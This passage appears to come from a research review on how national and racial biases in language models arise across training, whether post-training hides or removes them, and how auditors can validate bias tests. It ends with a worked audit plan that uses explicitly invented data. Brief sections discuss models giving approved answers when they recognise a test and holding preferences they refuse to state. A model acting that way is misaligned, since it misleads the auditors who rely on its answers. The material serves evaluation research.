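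The two studies also have few models in common. Qwen 2.5 and Mistral had the largest shifts in Bladon and Bent's forced-choice study, but Elbouanani and colleagues tested only the post-trained versions of both. Llama 3 8B is the only model that both studies tested before and after post-training, and its shift was among the smallest in the forced-choice study. Model size may matter too. Bladon and Bent used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, while Elbouanani and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion and found larger biases in larger models (0.105 against 0.076). National associations that are weak in a small base model could be strong in a large one.

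A base model's near-zero score in a forced choice doesn't rule out the associations that sentence classification reveals. Running both tests on the same pairs of base and post-trained models, starting with Qwen 2.5, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task.

### A possible cause and the actual cause

Waight and colleagues found that extra training on Chinese state media made a small model's answers friendlier to the Chinese government. Experiments like this can show that text is able to cause bias, but they don't show why Qwen favors China. Its preference might come from similar text, from examples used in post-training, or from both. To find the cause, researchers would have to change one of these in Qwen's own training and see whether the preference disappears.

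*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions of three model families with the documents used to train them. It covered eight policy issues, one of which was open foreign policy. In OLMo 3, the only family with data from every training stage, the model's positions correlated with those in its training data at 0.91 to 0.96. The base model already leaned the same way as the post-trained versions, though less strongly.

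These correlations can't identify which training stage gave the model its positions, because the data at every stage leaned the same way. A model that learned its positions entirely in post-training would still match the data from earlier stages. The post-training data contained a smaller share of political documents but was more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6 to 1 in the example answers, compared with 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't establish causation.

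### Following one model through training

When a developer releases checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved throughout training, researchers can see when a bias appears. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from several model families. One of their tests contains 216 pairs of sentences about nationality, each with one sentence that expresses a stereotype and one that contradicts it. They recorded which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, after adjusting for length.

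| Stage of OLMo 2 1B | Stereotyped sentence more probable |
|---|---|
| Before training | 83 of 216 (38.4%) |
| After 7% of the main pretraining | 110 of 216 (50.9%) |
| End of the main pretraining | 115 of 216 (53.2%) |
| After training on example answers | 122 of 216 (56.5%) |
| After training on preferred replies | 125 of 216 (57.9%) |
| Final version | 125 of 216 (57.9%) |

Most of the rise happened very early, while the model was still learning basic language. The later increase of 10 pairs is about 1.4 times the standard error of a single count (about 7), so it may be due to chance. The untrained model scored 38.4% before it had learned any stereotypes, so 50% is not a reliable neutral point for these sentences, and changes between stages are more informative than the distance from 50%.

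Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three models for stereotypes about gender, race and profession. They disrupted the word that names a group, which weakened the stereotype, and then restored parts of the internal activity. Activity copied from the base model restored the stereotype in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and copying in the other direction gave the same result. Post-training seems to leave these associations largely in place. No one has shown that this also holds for preferences between rival states.

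The study by Vo and colleagues supports a similar division. In Olmo-3-7B, the share of questions with a fixed answer that held across scenarios rose only from 9.8% in the base model to 12.6% at the end of training, while the share with a fixed answer that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. After training on example answers, the most persistent preferences matched the base model's favorite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent. By analogy, a national preference that holds across many scenarios might come from pretraining. But this inference can be wrong, since Qwen's preference for China appeared in nearly every kind of dispute but not in the base model.

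Other preferences clearly arise later. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options stayed flat until training on preferred replies and then rose sharply, according to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026). A related reasoning model went through the same stages without this rise, but its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning rather than replies in conversations. The content of the data therefore seems to matter more than the name of the stage. The training method can matter too, since Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that models trained on the same preference data with different methods acquired different values.

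### Swapping the post-training

Checkpoints show when a bias becomes visible, but its cause may lie earlier in training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this problem by swapping the post-training data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They measured 32 biases in judgment, including ingroup bias and stereotyping, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the post-training data.

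Their starting models also show why a near-zero base score is hard to interpret. In one test of how prior beliefs affect logical judgments, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original post-training and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to +0.50. The exchange of data suggests that differences between pretrained models can remain hidden until post-training brings them out, so these scores alone don't establish that post-training created the biases.

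The same approach could answer the question for Qwen 2.5, although no published study appears to have tried it. Alibaba has released the base model but not its post-training data, so a full exchange isn't possible. Researchers could instead train the base model on the public post-training data for OLMo, then repeat the 31 scenarios. They should train Llama 3 8B on the same data for comparison and use several random seeds for each model.

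If Qwen again scored near +2.9 and Llama did not, the preference would have to come from Qwen's pretraining, because both models would have had the same post-training. If Qwen stayed close to zero, the most likely source would be Alibaba's own post-training. An intermediate score, such as +1.2, would suggest that both stages contribute. The researchers should also collect written answers from every version, since a shift in the probabilities of two letters may not change what the model writes to a user.

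## Telling removed bias from hidden bias

Suppose a base model rates Chinese people as less honest than Americans, and its post-trained version rates both groups equally. Post-training may have removed the bias, or it may have changed only the answer to that question. Other tests should give different results in the two cases.

| Where an auditor looks | Removed bias | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|
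| Direct questions | No gap between nations | No gap between nations |
| Word tests, stories and decisions | No gap | A gap in at least some of them |
| Internal activity | No association that shifts judgments of people | An association that can still shift them |
| After light further training | The gap stays away | The gap comes back easily |

The third row is easy to misread, because a model needs information about prejudice to answer ordinary questions. Without information about American distrust of China, for example, it couldn't explain an opinion poll on the subject. Finding that information inside a model is evidence of remaining bias only if the information also affects the model's judgments of Chinese people when nobody has asked what Americans think.

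### Prejudice triggered by dialect

The clearest evidence that post-training can hide a bias concerns race, not nations. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,019 tweets in African American English and the same tweets in Standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The prompts asked what a person who says this tends to be like, without mentioning race, and the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects. To measure open prejudice, they asked the models explicitly about African Americans.

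They then compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. A strength of zero means no stereotype, and favorability runs from −2 to +2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open stereotypes, strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Open stereotypes, favorability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect stereotypes, strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Dialect stereotypes, favorability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

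Open stereotypes became weaker and much more favorable, while dialect stereotypes showed no statistically significant change in strength or favorability. As the paper says, human feedback widened the gap between the two kinds of prejudice, but it did so by reducing open prejudice. The published spread across nine prompts gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to +0.09 for the change in the strength of the dialect stereotypes, which rules out a large drop but not a moderate rise.

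The prejudice also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text written by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. A general bias against nonstandard writing does not fully explain the results, because Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same stereotypes strongly enough to account for them.

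GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, and both are very old by late 2026. Still, one kind of test improved a great deal and another hardly changed, which is what we would expect if the bias were hidden rather than removed.

### Why post-training might raise indirect bias

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Its 9,232 prompts included direct and indirect ones, matched in length and wording. A direct prompt might ask how far the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet", while an indirect one asks the model to pair the words itself.

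| Test | Base | Post-trained | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Indirect: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Indirect, with names such as DeShawn and Jake | not reported | 38.5% | 50% |

Sun and colleagues propose that this happens because safeguards act only when the model represents "black" and "white" as race rather than color. In the smaller 8B version, they copied the internal activity for these words from the indirect prompts into a question about whether a word refers to race or color. Activity from the post-trained model pushed the answer toward color, while activity from the base model favored neither meaning much.

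If so, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias. Training the post-trained 8B model on 431 examples that treat ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race lowered stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%. Replacing the internal activity for the two words with activity from a prompt about race lowered them only to 71.2%.

This is good evidence that the meaning of the words matters, but weaker evidence for the full explanation. The 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the direct stereotypes before the extra training, so it was not a model that appeared unbiased while hiding a bias. Some of the 431 examples also described discrimination at work, and may have taught the model about fairness as well as the meaning of a word.

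The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% has another possible explanation. Base models often follow instructions poorly. If two-thirds of the base model's answers were effectively random and the rest were as stereotyped as the post-trained model's, it would score

0.66 × 50% + 0.34 × 91.4% ≈ 64%

Post-training could then have left the association unchanged and only made the answers more consistent. Either way, it didn't remove the association between "black" and negative words. It is less certain that this association is about people, because the post-trained model leaned slightly against the stereotype when tested with first names.

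### Retests on newer models

Research from 2026 confirms that dialect still affects models, but finds a less consistent contrast between open and hidden prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models from 2024 rate pairs of tweets on 12 traits. All three generally gave the African American English versions lower ratings for traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, naming the dialect reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B but not in GPT-4o-mini. When they rated both versions together, naming the dialect increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Bias that increases when the prompt names the dialect is hardly hidden, although the label referred to a way of writing and not a race.

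Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared them side by side. A developer who tested only the format used in training could have overestimated how well the training worked.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested for a bias closer to national bias. They gave ten models 260 statements in four kinds of English and measured the probabilities of adjectives describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. Compared with Standard American English, negative adjectives were typically about 17% more likely after African American English, 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin and 15% less likely after Standard Nigerian English.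 "Foreign" was 135% more likely for a prospective neighbor who used Pidgin.

Both Nigerian varieties point to the same country, so a simple bias against Nigerians can't explain their opposite results. The effects were only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial facts, such as whether someone likes red or blue. In addition, a language model had written the Nigerian sentences. An auditor who used nonnative English as a cue to Chinese nationality would face a similar problem, because a low rating might reflect the grammar.

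*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models. It tested seven, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on seven tasks. The paper concludes that models resist stereotypes when the test is obvious and reproduce them when it isn't, but some of its main results suggest the opposite. When asked directly to choose between two groups, GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer every time it did choose. When completing sentences, it refused 1.6% of the time and 57.4% of its answers were stereotyped. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, stereotyped answers make up as much as 77% of responses on the direct task and 56% on the indirect one.

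A more useful finding for national bias is that, in fill-in-the-blank prompts comparing five rich countries with five poor ones, the models refused 5.7% of the time when the description was negative and 0.2% when it was positive. A model might likewise decline to say which of two peoples is deceitful but readily say which is honorable, so an auditor should ask both questions.

### How far this carries over to nations

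If Sun and colleagues are right, a post-trained model should show less bias when a prompt says "Chinese people" than when only a surname, a city or an accent implies nationality. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) offers some support, as its results suggest that safeguards respond more to a stated identity than to one implied by dialect. But the identity in that test was the user's, not that of a group the model was judging.

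The little evidence about countries doesn't clearly fit this prediction. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, Qwen favored the real China more strongly than the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong". Country names are also rarely as ambiguous as "black" ("Georgia" is an exception), so a model is less likely to miss their meaning. Strengthening a model's representation of a group may not always help, either. Javed and colleagues reduced Mistral-7B's hedging about human rights by weakening its representation of the group's identity, the reverse of what worked for race.

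*Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) reports that preferences between groups, including nationalities, can persist inside models that refuse to state them. Three other findings about models' outputs also resemble hidden bias, to varying degrees.

An instruction to answer neutrally only halved Qwen's preference for China. The remaining preference still appeared in answers to a direct question, so it was not hidden. Qwen's written choices were evenly split while the probabilities behind them still favored China, which is closer to hidden bias. To meet the definition used here, however, the preference would also have to affect something that Qwen writes or decides.

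DeepSeek's penalty for Chinese-backed policies appeared only when Chupilkin asked for reasons. But both prompts asked openly for a rating, and asking for reasons may have changed the task by raising concerns such as data security.

*StereoTales* fits best, because models wrote stereotypes that they rated as harmful when asked, but it has no results for individual nations.

None of the three findings comes from a study that ran both direct and indirect tests on a model before and after post-training, so they can't show whether post-training hid a bias or never affected it.

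### When a gap doesn't mean hidden bias

Direct and indirect tests may simply measure different things. For example, Apsel and Jones tested models on neutral words. In the word association test, models tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. But when the models rated how pleasant the two kinds of word are, the ratings did not differ significantly.

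Developers have no reason to train a model to hide its opinion of the word "cause". The gap probably arises because the model rates a word by its meaning, but in the association test it chooses which of two words fits better. The ratings comparison used only four words of each kind, so it could have missed a real difference, and Claude's result was close to significant (p = 0.069). Still, the example shows why a gap alone is weak evidence of hidden bias.

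The same could happen with nations. A model might rate Americans and Chinese people as equally honest but associate honesty more strongly with one group in word lists. If that association affects nothing else, calling it a hidden prejudice exaggerates its importance. If it also changes whom the model recommends for a job, the equal ratings are misleading.

Different measures can't explain everything, however, since reasoning weakened Claude's social stereotypes but not its associations with neutral words.

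### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether post-training removes or hides national bias, researchers need a model such as Olmo-3-7B, which has a public version from each stage of training. They would give every version the same tests about Americans, Chinese people and Brazilians.

1. **Match the tests.** Every test should concern the same trait, such as honesty. The model rates each group, assigns words such as "honest" and "deceitful", writes stories about a business deal and chooses between two equally qualified partners. Neutral words such as "cause" and "restore" show how large a gap can arise without any social bias.
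2. **Check that the base model can do the tasks.** Each prompt includes a few solved examples on unrelated subjects. If the base model can't reliably sort "robin" and "trout" into birds and fish, its score on nations says little.
3. **Look inside.** The researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell honest characters from deceitful ones in stories that mention no nationality. They then apply it to identical stories about an American and a Chinese person. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so they also have to weaken the internal pattern it found and see whether the model's decisions change.
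4. **Retrain lightly.** Some copies of the post-trained model receive a little more training on an unrelated subject, such as cooking. Others receive 100 examples that favor Americans, or 100 that favor Chinese people.

Using opposite sets of examples matters because almost any model will learn a bias if someone trains it to. Hidden bias predicts that the old preference will return more easily than its opposite can form. Here are two invented sets of results:

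| Share of choices favoring Americans over Chinese people (invented data) | Removed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, choice of partner | 70% | 70% |
| Post-trained model, choice of partner | 50% | 50% |
| Post-trained model, roles in stories | 50% | 66% |
| Choice of partner after training on cooking | 50% | 61% |
| Choice of partner after 100 examples favoring Americans | 60% | 72% |
| Choice of partner after 100 examples favoring Chinese people | 40% | 46% |

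In the first set, one kind of example moves the model 10 points toward Americans and the other moves it 10 points toward Chinese people. In the second, the same amount of training moves it 22 points toward Americans but only 4 toward Chinese people. Even the cooking text brings back about half of the original preference.

The researchers should repeat the retraining with several random seeds, because 100 examples can have quite different effects from run to run. They should also run all the tests after each stage of post-training. Suppose training on example answers closed the gap in direct ratings but not in stories, and training on preferred replies then closed the gap in stories too. The first stage would have hidden the bias, and the second would have partly removed it.

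None of the studies described here retrained a model to see whether a bias it had lost would return. When a model's weights are private, outside auditors can usually run only the matched tests, and only on the finished model. They could find a gap between its direct answers and its decisions, but they couldn't tell whether post-training had caused the gap without the developer's help.

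## Checking that the tests measure bias, with a worked test plan

A gap between a model's direct answers and its decisions means little if one of the tests doesn't measure bias. Psychologists validated most of these tests on people, and a test that works for people may not work for a model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares using human tests on models to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

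Psychologists often describe the answer to a test item, *X*, with a simple equation:

*X* = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the trait, α is a starting level, ε is noise, and the loading λ is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Sühr and colleagues estimated the loading for a personality item about being inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the loading was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%.

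The comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage because repeated runs of one model differ mostly through random sampling, so they would produce low loadings even if the model's attitude were perfectly stable. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer. An auditor therefore needs another source of variation, such as different models or different people for the model to judge.

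Similar human and model averages don't prove that a test works either. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item, and half of the items are reverse-worded. Scoring converts the answers to those items from 4 to 2, so the model's average is 3. This is within the range of human averages on the same test, 2.89 to 3.66.

### Stability under rewording and reordering

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models a political questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When not told to pick one, three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer. After the models were told to pick one, small changes to the opening question made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 23 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. The largest shifts in the overall results were larger than the distance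 between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

When the two models wrote free text instead, such as a blog post, their usual position reversed on about a third of the statements. Every reversal went from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text. Random instability would produce reversals in both directions, so the multiple-choice format probably encouraged agreement.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. After the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the base models chose almost evenly among the options, while instruction-tuned models varied more.

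A model that splits its answers evenly can appear to agree with a particular population. If 55% of people in one country and 90% in another say yes to a question, a model that answers at random will seem closer to the first country. Random answering may also explain some of the near-zero scores that Bladon and Bent found in base models. But the census survey asks about personal facts, such as health insurance, so its results are weak evidence about how models judge nations.

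Newer models do better on some of these checks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. When the items were reworded, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test.

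The direction of a result may be more stable than its size. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the political questionnaire by citing a finding that models lean the same way on several tests. This is compatible with the earlier criticism, because when Röttger and colleagues reworded the questions for two models, both stayed in the same quarter of the political map.

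### Separating a stance from a habit of agreeing

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect in people is about 10%. Adding "not" to a question is a poor way to detect it, because a "yes" to "Isn't China a threat?" can be ambiguous.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, instead swap the two outcomes in a statement. One statement is that a formal US promise to defend Taiwan would help stability in the area more than harm it, and the reversed version is that the promise would harm stability more than help it.

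Answers run from +2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". The researchers then change signs where necessary so that positive scores always favor the United States and negative scores favor China. If *a* is the score for the original statement and *r* the score for the reversed one, then

net bias = (*a* + *r*)/2

swing = |*a* − *r*|/2

| Answers to the Taiwan statements | *a* | *r* | Net bias | Swing |
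|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agrees with the original, disagrees with the reverse | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Strongly agrees with the original, agrees with the reverse | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

The study covered seven topics in English and Mandarin, with 64 runs of each version, for a total of 19,712 answers. The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. All 11 models moved toward China when prompted in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. Prompts in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so most of the shift isn't a general effect of using a language other than English.

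Mistral and Qwen had the same published swing, 0.22, but net biases of +0.05 and −0.73. Guey and colleagues conclude that the two models acquiesce equally and that only Qwen has a real stance. The published swing can't support the claim of equal acquiescence. For any one topic, the swing equals the size of the model's average answer before any change of sign. Mistral's average across all topics was +1.22, so its swing would average at least 1.22 if calculated topic by topic.

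The researchers must have averaged over topics first, which cancels most of the agreement. Agreeing with the original statement favors the United States on four topics and China on three, so a model that answered +1.22 to everything would have a swing of only (4 − 3)/7 × 1.22 = 0.17. An auditor should report the average raw agreement instead. The net bias doesn't have this problem.

Mistral's neutrality is also an average over two languages. On the South China Sea, it scored +0.41 in English and −1.32 in Mandarin.

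The statements are about policies, so a score can reflect an opinion about a policy rather than bias for or against a country. For example, GPT-5.3 scored −1.25 on tariffs because it tended to answer that US tariffs on Chinese goods disrupt trade more than they protect economic security. Many Americans who distrust China would agree with that answer.

### Agreement between tests and with behavior

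If two tests measure the same trait, their scores should rise and fall together. Salnikov and colleagues checked this by having models judge each country's account of history both alone and alongside another country's. They report broadly the same order both ways, with American and British accounts accepted more often than Chinese and Soviet ones. This shows that the format made little difference, but not that either format measures bias, because both used the same texts.

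Scores on related traits should also correlate. Across the 17 models that Jung and colleagues tested, sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47, about what theory predicts. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.77. The correlation could also arise because post-training teaches some models to reject offensive statements, which would lower their scores on both tests regardless of how they behave otherwise.

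The tests did worse at predicting behavior. Jung and colleagues compared sexism scores with the wording of reference letters for men and women, and racism scores with the neighborhoods that models recommended to Black and white users. In both cases, models with lower test scores tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters that emphasized women's warmth. The researchers suggest that blunt test items trigger safeguards that a request for a letter does not. They used only one task per trait, so another task might give a different result.

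*Bias in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that three standard measures based on predicting the next word had no significant correlation with bias in bedtime stories, user personas or English exercises. The model rated least biased by the standard measures was also the least biased in these longer texts no more often than expected by chance.

Some indirect tests do predict decisions, as the word test by Bai and colleagues did, but the decisions in that study closely mirrored the word lists. The EcoLevels framework, from *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025), may help explain this. It sorts tests into levels and predicts stronger correlations within a level than between levels. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats real users should therefore include a task that resembles real use.

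None of these studies separates dehumanization from dislike. Even the traditional emotion lists used with human participants often fail to do so. Separating the two requires measuring each in more than one format, as in the plan below.

### Equal meaning across languages

A test has measurement invariance if equal levels of a trait produce the same distribution of answers in every group. When the groups are two languages, a rating of 80 has to mean the same thing in both.

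Comparisons between languages can go wrong if α or λ in the equation for test items differs between them. If α is higher in Chinese, every nation's rating rises and the gaps between nations stay the same. If λ differs, the gaps change. Suppose λ is 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Chinese. The same underlying difference of 10 between two nations then appears as 8 points in English and 4 in Chinese.

Careful translation doesn't rule this out. Guey and colleagues had their statements translated into Chinese and back, which checks meaning but not how a model uses the answer scale. An auditor can check the scale with anchors, which are descriptions of fictional people with no stated nationality. If the model rates the same two people 20 points apart in English and 10 points apart in Chinese, its rating gaps in the two languages aren't directly comparable.

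### Refusals, recognized tests and biased judges

The way an auditor scores refusals can greatly change the result. In Guey and colleagues' study, ByteDance's Seed model took no side in 57.7% of its answers. Its average score is −1.70 when those answers are left out, but counting them as zero gives −1.70 × (1 − 0.577) = −0.72, which makes the model look less than half as biased.

Answers that take no side also vary. Röttger and colleagues read 100 unusable answers and found that 63% argued for both sides and only 6% were plain refusals. A refusal isn't evidence that the model is neutral. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) describes models that decline to compare groups openly, while a classifier applied to Mistral's internal activity finds preferences between countries. Such preferences may never affect an answer, but an auditor should still count balanced answers separately from refusals.

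A model that recognizes a test may give the approved answer. Rewriting familiar items, as Jung and colleagues did, prevents a model from reciting memorized answers, but a blunt question about a nationality is still obviously a test. Morehouse and colleagues point to the cover stories that social psychologists use to hide a study's purpose. An auditor can check whether a cover story works by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what the prompt seems designed to find out.

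Artificial prompts can themselves create differences in a model's answers. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) found some unexpected results about race and suggests that the templates used wording that is unusual in training text. Writers often mention race only when they assume readers would not expect it. Similarly, an American newspaper rarely calls someone "an American nurse". Asking about a neutral trait, such as being left-handed, would show how much the answers change simply because a trait is mentioned.

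Judges need checking as well. Guey and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the 1,505 free-text answers, even though it was the most pro-American model they tested. A Chinese model acting as judge agreed with it 97.9% of the time. Comparison with a person was more useful. The person labeled 150 especially difficult answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 82.7% of them, and the two chose opposite sides in only seven cases. *Not in My Backyard* (2025) also uses human labels as its standard.

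### A worked test plan

The auditor first defines dehumanization in writing. This is difficult to do clearly. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, an expert gave three specifications of hate-based rhetoric the lowest score for clarity. In this plan, dehumanization covers both overt dehumanization and infrahumanization. Dislike means feeling cold toward people or expecting them to be unkind.

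The rivals are Americans and Chinese people, and the neutral nations are Brazil and Indonesia. The auditor tests the base and post-trained versions of one open model in English and Chinese. Four instruments measure the two traits in two formats:

| Trait | Rating from 0 to 100 | Choice between two words |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanization | Ascent scale | **Human words:** a uniquely human emotion or one shared with animals, equally kind and pleasant |
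| Dislike | Feeling thermometer | **Kind words:** a prosocial emotion or an antisocial one, equally human |

In the real task, the model reads an injury claim file and recommends a payment of up to $10,000. The claimant's nationality appears only among the personal details.

The prompts describe people in 200 roles, such as "a Chinese nurse" and "an American nurse". For each role, the auditor subtracts the Chinese person's score from the American's, which removes the model's opinion of the role itself. A positive gap always means the model treated the Chinese person worse. Each prompt has eight versions, which vary the wording and the order of the options or details. The total is 4 nations × 200 roles × 5 tests × 2 languages × 2 model versions × 8 prompt versions = 128,000 prompts.

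**Sample size.** If the gap varies between roles with a standard deviation of 15 points, the smallest average gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × 15/√200 ≈ 3.0 points

This is just enough to detect the 3.1-point gap that real Americans showed for Chinese people on the Ascent scale. Repeating the same 200 roles more often makes each score more precise, but it can't replace a wider range of roles. The auditor should also name the main comparison in advance, because five tests in four combinations of language and version give 20 gaps, and at least one will probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

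The results below are invented. The first four columns of numbers are average Ascent ratings, and the last two are gaps between Americans and Chinese people.

| Version and language (invented data) | Americans | Chinese people | Brazilians | Indonesians | Human-word gap | Payment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, English | 95 | 89 | 94 | 93 | 9 percentage points | $410 |
| Base, Chinese | 97 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 8 percentage points | $390 |
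| Post-trained, English | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 8 percentage points | $360 |
| Post-trained, Chinese | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 percentage points | $340 |

In English, the base model rates Americans 95 and Chinese people 89, a gap of 6 points. The two neutral nationalities, Brazilians and Indonesians, differ by only 1 point and average 93.5, so 4.5 points of the gap come from a low rating of Chinese people and 1.5 from a high rating of Americans. Martorell and colleagues also used a neutral pair as a control in their study of requests for power, and found a bias of −0.004 for that pair, indistinguishable from zero.

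The gap falls from 6 points in English to 3 in Chinese, but the bias may be the same if the model's ratings are more compressed in Chinese. Suppose the model rates two anchors 95 and 75 in English, and 96 and 86 in Chinese. The anchors are 20 points apart in English but only 10 in Chinese, so a 3-point gap in Chinese corresponds to 3 × 20/10 = 6 points in English, the same as the gap measured there.

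The post-trained model rates everyone 100 but still offers Chinese claimants less. If each payment gap has a standard error of $100, the drop in the gap from $410 to $360 could easily be chance.

**Correlations.** The next table shows how the gaps correlate across the 200 roles in the base model's English answers. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which are correlations between the gaps from one half of the prompt versions and the gaps from the other half.

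| Invented data | Ascent scale | Thermometer | Human words | Kind words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent scale | (0.85) | | | |
| Thermometer | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Human words | 0.60 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Kind words | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.35 | (0.82) |
| Payments | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The two dehumanization tests correlate at 0.60 and the two dislike tests at 0.62, even though each pair uses different formats. The Ascent scale and thermometer share a format but measure different traits, and they correlate at only 0.45. When both the trait and the format differ, the correlations fall to 0.20 and 0.22. We would expect this pattern if dehumanization and dislike are separate traits and the tests can distinguish between them. With 200 roles, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.60 correlation is about 0.50 to 0.68, which doesn't overlap with the interval for the 0.22 correlation (0.08 to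 0.35).

To find out whether dehumanization predicts payments beyond dislike, the auditor puts both ratings in one regression. The standardized effect of the Ascent gap is

(0.50 − 0.25 × 0.45)/(1 − 0.45²) ≈ 0.49

The same calculation for the thermometer gives 0.03. In this example, the model assigns lower pay in the roles where it rates the Chinese person as less human, and dislike adds almost nothing. Because the thermometer measures dislike imperfectly, adjusting for it alone may leave some dislike unaccounted for, so the auditor should repeat the analysis with the kind-word gap included.

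Other results would lead to different conclusions:

| Result (invented data) | Dehumanization | Mere dislike | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after rewording or reordering | Remains | Remains | Disappears or changes sign |
| Ascent scale with human words | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Ascent scale with kind words | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Ascent scale with thermometer | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Effect of Ascent gap on payments, adjusted for thermometer | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

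If the model merely dislikes a group, its Ascent ratings correlate with kind words as strongly as with human words, and they add nothing to what the thermometer ratings show about payments. In the last column, the two rating scales correlate only with each other, which suggests that they reflect a habit in how the model uses numbers. A US–China gap no larger than the gap between Brazil and Indonesia would also count as noise.

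The auditor can't calculate these correlations for the post-trained model's Ascent ratings, because the ratings are all equal. The word choices and payments still vary. If human words predict payments after the auditor adjusts for kind words, there is dehumanization that affects a real task and doesn't show up in the ratings.

A correlation near zero doesn't always mean there is no bias. If a model paid every Chinese claimant exactly $400 less, the payment gap would be the same in all 200 roles, so it couldn't correlate with anything. The auditor would know that the model discriminates but not whether dehumanization or dislike caused it. Running the plan on several dozen models and correlating their average gaps could help, provided that the models aren't all built on the same few base models.
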